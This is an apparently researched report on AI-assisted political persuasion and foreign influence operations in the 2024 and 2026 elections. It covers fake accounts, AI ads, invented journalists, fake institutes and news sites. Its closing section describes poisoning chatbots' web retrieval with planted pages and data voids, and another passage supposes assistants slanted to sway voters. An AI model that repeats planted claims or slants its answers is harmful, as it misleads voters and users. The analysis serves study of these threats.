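Perhaps most importantly, the participants heard only one side. In a real campaign, a voter who talks to one candidate's chatbot will also see the other candidate's advertisements, argue with relatives and read the news. If both candidates use equally good chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out. The choice of subjects matters too, because the debaters picked policy positions that they expected to argue persuasively, while a campaign has to contest whatever election it faces.

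Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in their survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60. The researchers then estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per vote and video advertisements $100, but they assumed that the video would keep only 1 per cent of its effect and the chatbot would keep all of it. At 14 per cent, the advertisements would cost about $7 per vote. The researchers also counted a change of opinion about college fees as a vote in both estimates.

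### From one conversation to an election

To see what these results might mean for an election, suppose that a chatbot wins over 10 of every 100 voters it talks to, reaches 2 per cent of the electorate, and keeps 40 per cent of its effect until election day. The change in the candidate's vote share is the effect per conversation $s$, multiplied by the share of voters reached $r$ and the share of the effect that remains $k$:

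$$s \times r \times k = 10 \times 0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.08 \text{ points}$$

Suppose 200,000 people in a country with 10 million voters talk to a chatbot that promotes one candidate. It persuades 20,000 of them, and 8,000 still support the candidate on election day. If all 8,000 would otherwise have voted for the main opponent, the gap between the two candidates changes by 16,000 votes, or 0.16 percentage points.

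That would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000. But it wouldn't overturn a one-point lead, which would require raising the candidate's share by 0.5 points. The table shows the effects of different improvements to the campaign.

| Invented campaign | Shift per person (points) | Voters reached | Effect remaining | Change in vote share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 2% | 40% | 0.08 |
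| Twice as persuasive | 20 | 2% | 40% | 0.16 |
| No fading | 10 | 2% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Larger audience | 10 | 12.5% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Slanted everyday assistant | 1 | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |

The original campaign would fall well short even if none of the effect faded. To overturn the lead through persuasiveness alone, it would have to win over more than 62 of every 100 people it talked to, and no experiment has come close to that. Overturning the lead by reaching more people would take an audience only about six times as large as in the original example.

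The original example is generous because it treats a shift of 10 points on an agreement scale as winning over 10 voters in 100. The American experiment found shifts of only 2 to 4 points in candidate preference. With a shift of 3 points, the campaign would change the vote share by 0.024 points. Reaching 2 per cent of voters would not be easy either. At the response rate of the Meta advertisement, showing it once to every voter would get a response from only 0.9 per cent of them.

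AI companies can reach people much more easily, because hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In the last row of the table, half of all voters use an assistant with a slight slant, and regular use keeps its effect from fading. This assistant is only a tenth as persuasive as the original chatbot but changes the vote share six times as much.

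This resembles Barnes's assistant bot, but the numbers in that row are guesses. Most people use assistants for things other than choosing a candidate, and people who use several competing assistants might notice if one is slanted. The experiments tested brief conversations meant to persuade, so they don't show how much a slight slant would change votes over a year of ordinary use.

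## What have AI-assisted campaigns achieved so far?

The AI-assisted influence operations that researchers have exposed produced a great deal of text, images and video, but few people outside their own networks of fake accounts seem to have noticed. Reaching even 2 per cent of an electorate would be a remarkable success for most of them. A handful of fakes did draw hundreds of thousands of views or more, mostly after accounts with large followings shared them.

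### What the trackers have found

OpenAI gave the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale to the likely Chinese accounts that posted about tariffs. OpenAI sees only its own users and has an interest in showing that it catches operators early.

In January 2023, researchers at OpenAI and two American universities predicted that generative AI would bring more operators, larger campaigns and more persuasive content. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) later reviewed nine operations, most of them Russian or Chinese, for the analytics company Graphika. In *Cheap Tricks*, they report that campaigns had become faster and larger but not more convincing. Some video presenters' lips moved out of time with their words, and some profile pictures still had a watermark from the software that made them. One network of 11 websites tried to hide that its articles came from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, but some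 of its images showed the CGTN logo.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also found little engagement with AI-assisted campaigns. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-Chinese YouTube channels, published more than 4,500 videos with AI voice-overs and collected 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 per video. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy count it as a failure because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Bots may also have supplied many of the views. But many people watch videos without commenting, so a lack of comments is better evidence that viewers didn't care about a video than that nobody watched it.

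Graphika's finding that such networks mostly fail is more credible because the company sells analysis of them and would benefit if they seemed dangerous. However, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy chose the cases themselves and could choose only from operations that somebody had caught.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Two Six, a US security contractor, trained software to find accounts that post automatically or misrepresent who runs them. Over the three years, the number of posts from these accounts halved. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russian accounts and doubled among the pro-Chinese ones. The pro-Russian accounts went from a median of two languages to six, and more of them now stop posting for part of each day, as a person would to sleep. Two Six infers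 from these changes that operators are using AI to improve their posts rather than to write more of them, but it can't observe the operators directly.

In all three years, the typical account got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. But about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers, averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, and created much of what the other accounts repeated.

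Other researchers have counted sharp increases in output. Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos from a single Russian operation in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian operators' imitation of Western news brands rose by 850 per cent in a year. These counts don't necessarily contradict Two Six's findings, which cover only X. Two Six also leaves out accounts created to spread a single story, and accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. Some of the fake accounts in the 2026 midterms seem to fall into these two categories. On average, about one in seven of the accounts Two Six's software flagged did not belong on the list.

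### The elections of 2024

Technology companies had warned of AI-made fakes before the 2024 US presidential election. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of American politicians, and that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 in the month before the vote. Many of these requests may have been jokes, and a determined user could have used another tool. Meta concluded that the impact of AI on that year's elections was "modest and limited in scope", though it was partly judging its own platforms.

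In one of the most widely viewed Russian fakes of that campaign, a paid actor claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run in 2011. The video appeared on the website of an invented San Francisco television station and got seven million views on X alone, according to The Daily Beast's *Russian Troll Farm Cooked Up Viral Harris Hit-and-Run Lie*. Days before the vote, a video that seemed to come from the same operation showed a supposed Haitian immigrant boasting of voting twice in Georgia. KIOS's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024) reports that state officials called it fake the day it appeared and federal officials blamed Russia a day later.

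AI was more important in a network that researchers at Clemson University found on X. At least 686 accounts used language models to write more than 130,000 posts, about 190 each, supporting Donald Trump and Republican candidates in several Senate races. The accounts had few followers, so they replied to popular posts, where other people's followers might see the replies. The researchers thought the operators were probably American, because they cared about issues such as a voter identification law in North Carolina (reported in Russian by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, *согласно отчету, 'X уже несколько месяцев находится под наплывом армии ботов'*).

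### Storm-1516 in the 2026 midterms

In September 2026, US intelligence officials told Congress that China and Iran were trying to influence voters ahead of the 3 November midterm elections, but that Russia was the most active adversary. Two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, spoke publicly about the Russian campaign in October, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026).

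Storm-1516 probably had the widest reach of the Russian operations, and it also seems to have made the Harris and Georgia videos. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), it has been active since 2023 and is thought to employ former staff of the Internet Research Agency, and investigators have linked it to Russian military intelligence. It works in many countries. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 of its campaigns against Armenia, whose invented stories range from assassinations to marriage scandals.

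*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), an NPR report published by KPBS, describes how one Russian fake spread. On 20 October, a month-old X account with few followers posted two videos that baselessly accused James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of a crime. Fifteen accounts that looked like bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. All three had spread Storm-1516 stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other accounts then pasted these posts into replies to politicians and journalists. By the following evening, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

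One of the videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to the security company Alethea. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reports more than 1.3 million views for a single post, citing NBC News.

Those are large numbers, but one person can account for several views, and many of the people who saw the video couldn't vote in Texas. If half of the 857,000 views came from Americans, and Texans, who are about 9 per cent of the US population, accounted for 9 per cent of those, then Texans viewed the video about 39,000 times. If each view came from a different voter and the video turned 5 per cent of them against Talarico, who won, he lost about 1,900 votes in a state where roughly eight million people voted in the previous midterms. The true figure could be several times higher, because Texans presumably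 take more interest in a Texan candidate and other posts carried the same accusation. It could also be close to zero if bots inflated the views or most viewers already disliked him.

A week later, copies of a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Ohio, were also circulating. The Associated Press reported that the newscast used the name and photograph of a real former intern, who said the claims attributed to her were completely made up. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called it a "fairly low-tech fake". X removed the first posts of both the Brown and the Talarico videos, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares. The videos would be in at least Category Four on the Breakout Scale because NPR and the Associated Press covered them, even though both organisations reported that they were fake.

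### Matryoshka's inflated audience

A second Russian operation, Matryoshka (also called Operation Overload or Storm-1679), imitates news organisations. It began its US midterm campaign in early September. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos with CNN's logo in which fake celebrities told viewers not to vote for Democrats. Later clips impersonated celebrities including Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher.

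Bloomberg analysed 130 of the network's videos and fake newspaper pages from the month to 9 October. These items targeted 29 of the 36 governors' races and 20 of the 35 Senate races, according to Digi24's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*. Many had high view counts. One video that falsely accused Senator Amy Klobuchar of taking suspicious donations had 155,300 views, but UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* reports only two likes and no reposts. Another fake got 35,000 views on an account with 35 followers that had previously posted in Japanese.

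Genuine posts usually gain views gradually, but Matryoshka's could reach 200,000 views in the first hour and then stop gaining them. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) reports that Bloomberg and the researchers it consulted concluded that bots were inflating the counts. Nobody has established why, but high counts might make real users think a video is worth watching, or make whoever pays for the campaign think it is working. X suspended about 80 per cent of the accounts Bloomberg had identified, but new ones replaced them.

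Matryoshka had similar problems in Germany, where it targeted several state elections. The think tank ISD studied 269 of its posts there and found recycled stories, basic production errors and apparently limited reach.

### Doppelgänger and Spamouflage

Doppelgänger, the campaign that copies real newspapers, targeted American, Israeli and French voters at the same time in early October. CNA's post-election assessment, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, cites Alethea's finding that the campaign used more than 50 fake accounts, over 1,000 bots and more than 150,000 posts on X. These figures show the scale of the effort but don't measure its effect on voters.

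The Chinese network Spamouflage had hardly any outside audience when Ben Nimmo described it in 2020. It has since added AI-generated profile pictures and news presenters, with little apparent benefit. Four days before the 2026 US midterms, Graphika reported that Spamouflage accounts on X were posing as American voters and questioning the elections' integrity. In ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher who studied the Internet Research Agency's tweets, said there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He thinks the network has been more effective at harassing the Chinese diaspora. China's embassy denied any interference.

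One account in Graphika's report had more than 200,000 followers. It presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but had switched to divisive posts about the United States. Graphika couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked or bought it. Either would be a quick way to get followers, though people who followed the account for Philippine culture may not be very interested in posts about the United States.

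CNA cites New York Times and Politico reporting that foreign activity did not surge around election day. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. The foreign campaigns also differed in their targets. Storm-1516 and Matryoshka attacked Democrats, while the pro-Russian accounts in Two Six's study criticised the United States and Trump more in 2026 than they had criticised the country under President Biden. Himes and Warner said a classified report showed that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine.

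### One post in nine

Cyabra, a company that monitors social media for fake accounts, examined about 274,000 posts by 168,000 accounts on six midterm races in five states between 31 August and 19 October. It classified about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated, regardless of who ran them, and estimated that roughly one in nine posts showed signs of inauthentic activity. But real users drew 99.8 per cent of all views on X, according to UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026), a summary of a New York Times article.

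If one in nine posts on X was inauthentic, as in the whole sample, the average genuine post got about 60 times as many views as the average inauthentic one.

In some places, voters were more likely to meet fake accounts than the average suggests. Cyabra's *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* (2026) says that the activity was concentrated in the replies to candidates. In Georgia's race for governor, bots wrote one in four of these replies. Someone who read them to learn what other voters thought could have been misled, which is how synthetic consensus is supposed to work. Cyabra did not test whether this happened, and it couldn't establish who ran the accounts. The accounts attacked candidates of both parties, so some of their effects may have cancelled out.

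Cyabra's estimate of one post in nine is uncertain. Its software looks for signs such as simultaneous posting, recently created accounts and repeated talking points, but enthusiastic volunteers can show all of these. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine accounts, those errors would make up more than 7,000 of the 19,300. Cyabra also sells protection against fake accounts, so it has some interest in finding them. The accounts were not necessarily all AI either, since a vice president of the company said that real people ran some of the personas.

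### AI-made advertising

American campaigns also used AI openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted ads that campaigns had made or altered with AI and published updated totals several times in 2026.

| Date of count | Advertisements found | Money spent showing them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million |
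| Early October | 220 | over $137 million |
| Last weekend before the election | close to 300 | over $187 million |

The comparable figure for 2024 was about $50,000. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) explains that the project finds these advertisements by following news coverage, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for fakes itself. The project calls its totals an undercount because it misses AI use that nobody has disclosed or noticed. Some of the growth may be due to journalists and researchers looking harder, but the increase is far too large for that to explain all of it. Most of the money paid for showing the advertisements, so the spending doesn't mean that AI production was expensive. In May, $19.7 million was equivalent to about 1 per cent of all advertising spending in congressional and governors' races.

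More than 90 per cent of the $187 million supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. In Michigan, one advertisement showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, and another showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released a video of Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. El-Sayed and Talarico both won, and many of the Republicans supported by AI-made advertisements lost.

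The advertisements may have had an effect even where the candidates they supported lost, for example by reducing a defeat from six points to five. Nearly all the money supported Republicans in a year when voters were turning against them, so a comparison of winners and losers would mostly reflect the party's unpopularity. Campaigns also tend to spend most where they fear losing, so heavy spending can coincide with defeat even if the spending helps.

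Election results are a poor guide to whether AI advertising works. In the Republican primary in Texas, for example, a pro-Paxton advertisement used AI to show his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. Paxton won the primary and then lost the general election to Talarico, so judging AI advertising by results would suggest both that it works and that it fails.

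Strategists and voters who spoke to NPR gave reasons to doubt that the advertisements were especially persuasive. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, said that many were too absurd, and that effective advertisements often show real people telling true stories. One Texan remembered only that the AI advertisements he saw had seemed fake. But people can't reliably report what influenced them, and strategists have their own theories to defend. A proper test would show the AI-made version of an advertisement in some randomly chosen television markets and an ordinary version in others. Since ordinary advertisements in the 2016 presidential campaign had only small effects, the difference between the two versions would probably be even smaller.

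### Is distribution the bottleneck?

The most likely explanation for these weak results is that operators lack ways to get their content in front of people. Storm-1516 and Matryoshka offer a rough comparison, since both used AI to smear Talarico on X within weeks of each other. Matryoshka posted through accounts with almost no followers, and its videos got almost no likes or reposts. Storm-1516 had help from three large accounts, and its video spread widely. The comparison is imperfect because the accusations differed and bots may have inflated Storm-1516's views. But Storm-1516 got its seven million views in 2024 with a paid actor, so the quality of its AI can hardly be the main reason for its reach. Linvill told NPR that Russian operators increasingly pay influencers, who know what their audience wants to hear. An operator who saves money on production could spend it on influencers.

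Large-scale production can also give an operator more chances of having a fake spread by someone famous. In February 2025, Donald Trump Jr. and Elon Musk shared a Matryoshka video that carried the *E! News* logo and falsely claimed that the US government had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. Diena.lt's *Rusija patyliukais kuria melagienas, kurios pristatomos kaip žinios iš JAV* quotes an editor at NewsGuard who thinks that one or a few viral videos a year would draw attention to all the others. Vice President JD Vance has repeated a Storm-1516 story. Suppose that each fake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being spread by someone that famous. An operator who makes 130 fakes has about a 12 per cent chance of at least one success, and an operator who makes 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance. Cheaper content can therefore help an operator even if nearly every item fails, provided that a single success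 is valuable enough.

Critics of the reassuring view also point out that researchers can only study operations that have been detected. Those are probably clumsier than average, since clumsy operations are easier to catch. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may come to light much later and that targets have a reason to keep quiet. Private messaging apps are particularly hard to monitor. Cyabra's figure of 99.8 per cent doesn't rule out undetected operations, because its software would count a sufficiently convincing fake as a real user. But an operation that reaches millions of people is much harder to hide than one that reaches dozens, so an undetected campaign is more likely to be small or narrowly aimed.

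A small campaign could still matter in a close race. The hypothetical loss of 1,900 votes would not have changed the result of most Senate elections, but it is more than three times George W. Bush's margin in Florida in 2000. No study of the midterms is precise enough to rule out an effect of that size. An operator might also find it easier to discourage people from voting than to change their minds. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, thinks the last Russian posts before election day were mainly meant to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear.

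Effects could also build up over years, which would make a single election a poor test. Repeated posts can only have this effect if people see them, and most of the accounts in Two Six's study got almost no reactions in any of the three years, so their influence seems unlikely to have accumulated. A slow effect is more plausible for the 15 or so accounts with real followers, and for influencers who repeat Russian stories to the same audience every week.

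Image and language models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, and the fake accounts on X used more images and more languages, but people's responses didn't clearly improve. EDMO's *Orban has been defeated but what comes next* reports that in Hungary's 2026 election, a TikTok network used AI-generated videos and replaced its accounts whenever TikTok removed them. Viktor Orbán lost anyway, although, as with the Republican advertisements, that doesn't show how many votes the videos won. AI is still improving quickly, and evidence from 2024 is already old. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NPR that by 2028 voters won't be able to distinguish AI advertisements from ordinary ones, and he may well be right about how they will look.

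Better models would matter more if their output could attract its own audience, and there are early signs that it can. The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers who praised Trump, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Some accounts had more than 35,000 followers, individual posts got over half a million views, and Trump shared content from one of the accounts. The founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 and that one person could run the whole network.

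Nobody knows who ran these accounts. TikTok called them spam and saw no sign of a covert influence operation, although groups of accounts used identical language and the same characters. Even if the operators only wanted to make money from the attention, their success is relevant because they could later sell access to the same audience to someone with a political aim.

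## Can AI campaigns get into the news or control it?

An operator whose own accounts have no followers can try to reach readers by getting a column into a newspaper. Editors regularly publish columns by people they have never met, and in 2026 several of them turned out to have published writers who didn't exist. Other operators build websites that look like newspapers, or plant text where chatbots will find it. The companies that own the chatbots can change the answers directly.

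### Invented journalists

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users were in Iran and wrote prompts in Persian. It called their operation Bogus Bylines. The users had placed almost 100 articles under seven invented names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and more frequently after war broke out between the two countries.

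According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, the operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to check the draft against a particular outlet's submission rules, suggest edits, and then write an email pitching the article to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a biography for one of the seven journalists. Some of the seven had social media accounts, though a close look would have exposed them. X's transparency page linked the account of "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer, to West Asia, and Instagram's placed his account in Iran.

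One of Hoskins's columns reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people. Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post article, reports that the Star's editor, David Adlerstein, got the column from PeaceVoice, a small progressive organisation in Oregon that had been sending him material for years. He seldom used it because most of his readers are Republicans, but he found this column thoughtful and not a shrill attack on President Trump. He didn't check who Hoskins was because he knew PeaceVoice. Its director, Tom Hastings, had seen nothing in the column that favoured Iran, only legitimate criticism of the war.

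This is information laundering, in which a message passes through people who look independent until its origin is hidden. Both men considered the text carefully, but they judged it as an argument, and it was an ordinary one.

Other outlets were easier to get into. Middle East Monitor, a pro-Palestinian site in London, published at least 21 of the articles. Hoskins's pieces on the American site Daily Kos appeared in a community section that staff don't review before publication. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* also names the LA Progressive and cites CNN's finding that none of the outlets it identified was a major news organisation. Infobae reports at least 20 outlets, more than OpenAI does, perhaps because the two counted republished articles differently.

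Larger outlets have also published articles that an AI had apparently written. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired withdrew such articles by a "Margaux Blanchard", and nobody has established who was behind that name.

Nobody knows how many people read the Iranian articles. Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos together have more than three million Facebook followers, but most followers of a page never see most of its posts. The best sign of a real readership is one letter to the editor that Adlerstein received about the column. He said opinion pieces on national subjects rarely get one.

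In the agenda-setting experiments described earlier, a few articles in small outlets increased online discussion of a subject, which suggests what such an operation might achieve at best. The Iranian operators had access to more outlets than any of those experiments used. But the experiments published their articles in a single quiet week, while the operators averaged six or seven a month, many of them during a war that every news organisation was covering. Most of the outlets known to have published the operators' articles also had readers who were probably already critical of the war. The column in Port St. Joe is the exception, and may therefore have been the most valuable of the hundred.

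OpenAI thinks a commercial firm ran the operation for a client, but it could not identify the firm or show that the Iranian government was involved. VOA attributes the articles to agents of the Iranian regime, which goes further than OpenAI's evidence.

Influence campaigns used false personas to place articles on news sites before ChatGPT existed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, recalls that Russia did this on several independent news sites in 2016. In 2020 it recruited real freelance journalists, some of them American, who didn't know whom they were working for. AI let Persian speakers write like American columnists and meet a dozen editors' requirements without finding and paying such freelancers.

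### Fake institutes with real staff

The same OpenAI report describes a Russian operation that did pay people. OpenAI named it Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", a manager the operators invented. Through her they ran a Latin American organisation called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the region's Indian diaspora and its relations with India. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* says that Clark hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, and that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says the researchers interviewed regional experts in good faith. The available evidence suggests that the researchers did not know Russians employed them.

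The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, including some about salaries, hiring and firing. In these reports, they also claimed to have created an email address resembling that of Lima's education authority and instructed schools in Peru to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Some schools reportedly complied and sent photographs. The operators then claimed to have placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media. OpenAI found the stories, and a Polish member of the European Parliament had responded to one.

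During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators spread a fake recording of an employee of the state water company. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, he seemed to say that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків* describes a forged email in Ecuador that supposedly got schools to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and the American military contractor Erik Prince. OpenAI found matching local news reports and a denial by the education ministry.

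Because politicians in several countries commented, OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five on the Breakout Scale, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. The rating may overstate the operation's impact. The operators exaggerated and asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had not caused but could take credit for. An official denial also counts towards the rating, whether or not anybody in La Paz believed the water was about to stop. The forged emails and recordings seem to have caused the reported incidents, with no obvious help from the centre's research. The operators may have been building up the centre's reputation for later use, or they may have created it simply because they had a budget for a think tank.

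The International Burke Institute, the other Russian front, published copied research and listed experts without asking them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found that two of them, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute was founded. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whose article the site had posted, said she had no association with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the list included at least three current and former Council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

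The institute says it is a legitimate think tank. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented it at conferences and submitted articles on its behalf, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Posts about the institute got few views, though Telegram channels linked to the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI's ratings of these operations, and of the Iranian one it disrupted in 2024, tend to rise with the amount of help the operators got from real institutions:

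| Operation | Main way of reaching people | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035, Iran, 2024 | Its own websites and fake accounts | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Fake accounts | 2 |
| Burke Institute | Its own website, accounts and Telegram channels | 3 (low end) |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Real news outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Forgeries that officials and media responded to | 5 |

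Bogus Bylines offers the best comparison because the same people pushed similar messages through articles and social media comments. The comments typically got likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts. The articles would have earned a high rating even if hardly anybody had read them, because the scale gives points for appearing in real media.

OpenAI was struck by how closely both operations resembled sophisticated ones from before AI, according to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026). AI made some of the work easier, but the operations gained access through trusting editors, obedient headteachers and researchers who wanted a job.

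### Websites that look like newspapers

Operators who can't get their stories into an existing newspaper can create a fake one. The Ashland Daily Tidings in Oregon, founded in 1876, closed in 2023. A website using its name soon appeared, with a supposed staff of eight. KNKX's *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism* (2024) found that none of the eight was who they claimed to be. Scammers had used AI to write the articles and had stolen some of the bylines. One belonged to Joe Minihane, a British writer who had visited Oregon once, on holiday. Ten articles published under his name in a single month would have required more than 1,200 miles of travel.

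NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted 49 sites of mostly AI-written news in the spring of 2023, 1,271 by May 2025 and more than 2,000 by October 2025. Most of these sites exist to earn advertising money and have no political purpose. CopyCop, a Russian political network, had more than 300 sites by September 2025, according to Insikt Group.

Far less is known about their readers. *The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism* (Moore, Dahlke and colleagues, 2023) examined Americans' browsing records from the 2020 election and found that fewer than 5 per cent had visited any of an earlier generation of partisan sites posing as local newspapers. Search engines don't seem to help the newer sites much. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) cites an analysis of 65,000 English-language web pages by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that AI now produces more than half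 of them, but that humans had written about 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's results.

A fake newspaper can be useful without regular readers, because it gives people something to link to. In late 2023, DC Weekly, the Russian site that Wack and colleagues studied for its switch to AI, published a false story that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. The story reached members of Congress who were deciding on aid to Ukraine. Few of the people who repeated it were probably subscribers to DC Weekly. They saw it on social media, where a link to what looked like an American news site made it seem better sourced than a claim with no link. AI makes such sites very cheap, so an operator can afford to lose one whenever journalists expose it.

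### Planting text for chatbots

A newer reason to publish pages that nobody reads is that chatbots might. A chatbot that searches the web typically answers a question in four steps:

1. The language model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns pages that match.
3. Software extracts passages from some of those pages and adds them to the text the model is working from.
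4. The model writes an answer based largely on those passages, often with links.

The model cannot independently check a claim that it first encounters in step 3. It can compare passages with one another and with what it learned in training, and it can give more weight to reliable sources, but both methods need other information on the subject. If the model reads eight pages about who invaded Ukraine in 2022, a planted page probably won't be among them, because thousands of established pages cover the subject. But if somebody invented an accusation yesterday, all eight pages may be the fake or copies of it, and the model can mistake the copies for separate sources.

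In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. However, they had no conflicting sources to draw on, because nobody else had written about the subject.

Researchers disagree about how far Russia deliberately tries to influence chatbots and how well it works. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. In 2024 it published about 3.6 million articles, yet NewsGuard estimated that its main English site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. The network is presumably meant for another audience, which some researchers concluded was chatbots. They called the technique "LLM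 grooming", after large language models. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who helped run DC Weekly, told a Russian audience in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower rate. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, usually to point out that the claim was unverified or disputed.

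The gap is partly due to NewsGuard's questions. It picks claims it already knows to be circulating, and some of its questions assume the falsehood or ask for help spreading it. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary user would meet Russian propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots mostly cited the Pravda sites on narrow subjects about which reliable outlets had written little. Search engines and chatbots fill these gaps, called data voids, from poor sources. If volume alone could change chatbots' answers, the 3.6 million articles should have had some influence on well-covered subjects too.

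The two explanations can both be true. Data voids explain why a chatbot cites a Pravda site, but not why anybody built the network, and an operator who understands them can look for a void or create one by inventing a story. If data voids are the main cause, planted text can influence answers about obscure or very recent matters, mostly until reliable outlets write about them, but it would be much harder to change what a chatbot says about the war in general. This evidence does not rule out a slower effect through the training data of future models, which outsiders can hardly observe.

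An accusation against a candidate during early voting creates an almost ideal data void, a topic with little reliable information online. The morning after a Russian operation released its fake video about James Talarico, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused him of sexual abuse. Brandt reports that Google's Gemini, the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. Google's summary cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms. Neither responded to NewsGuard's request for comment.

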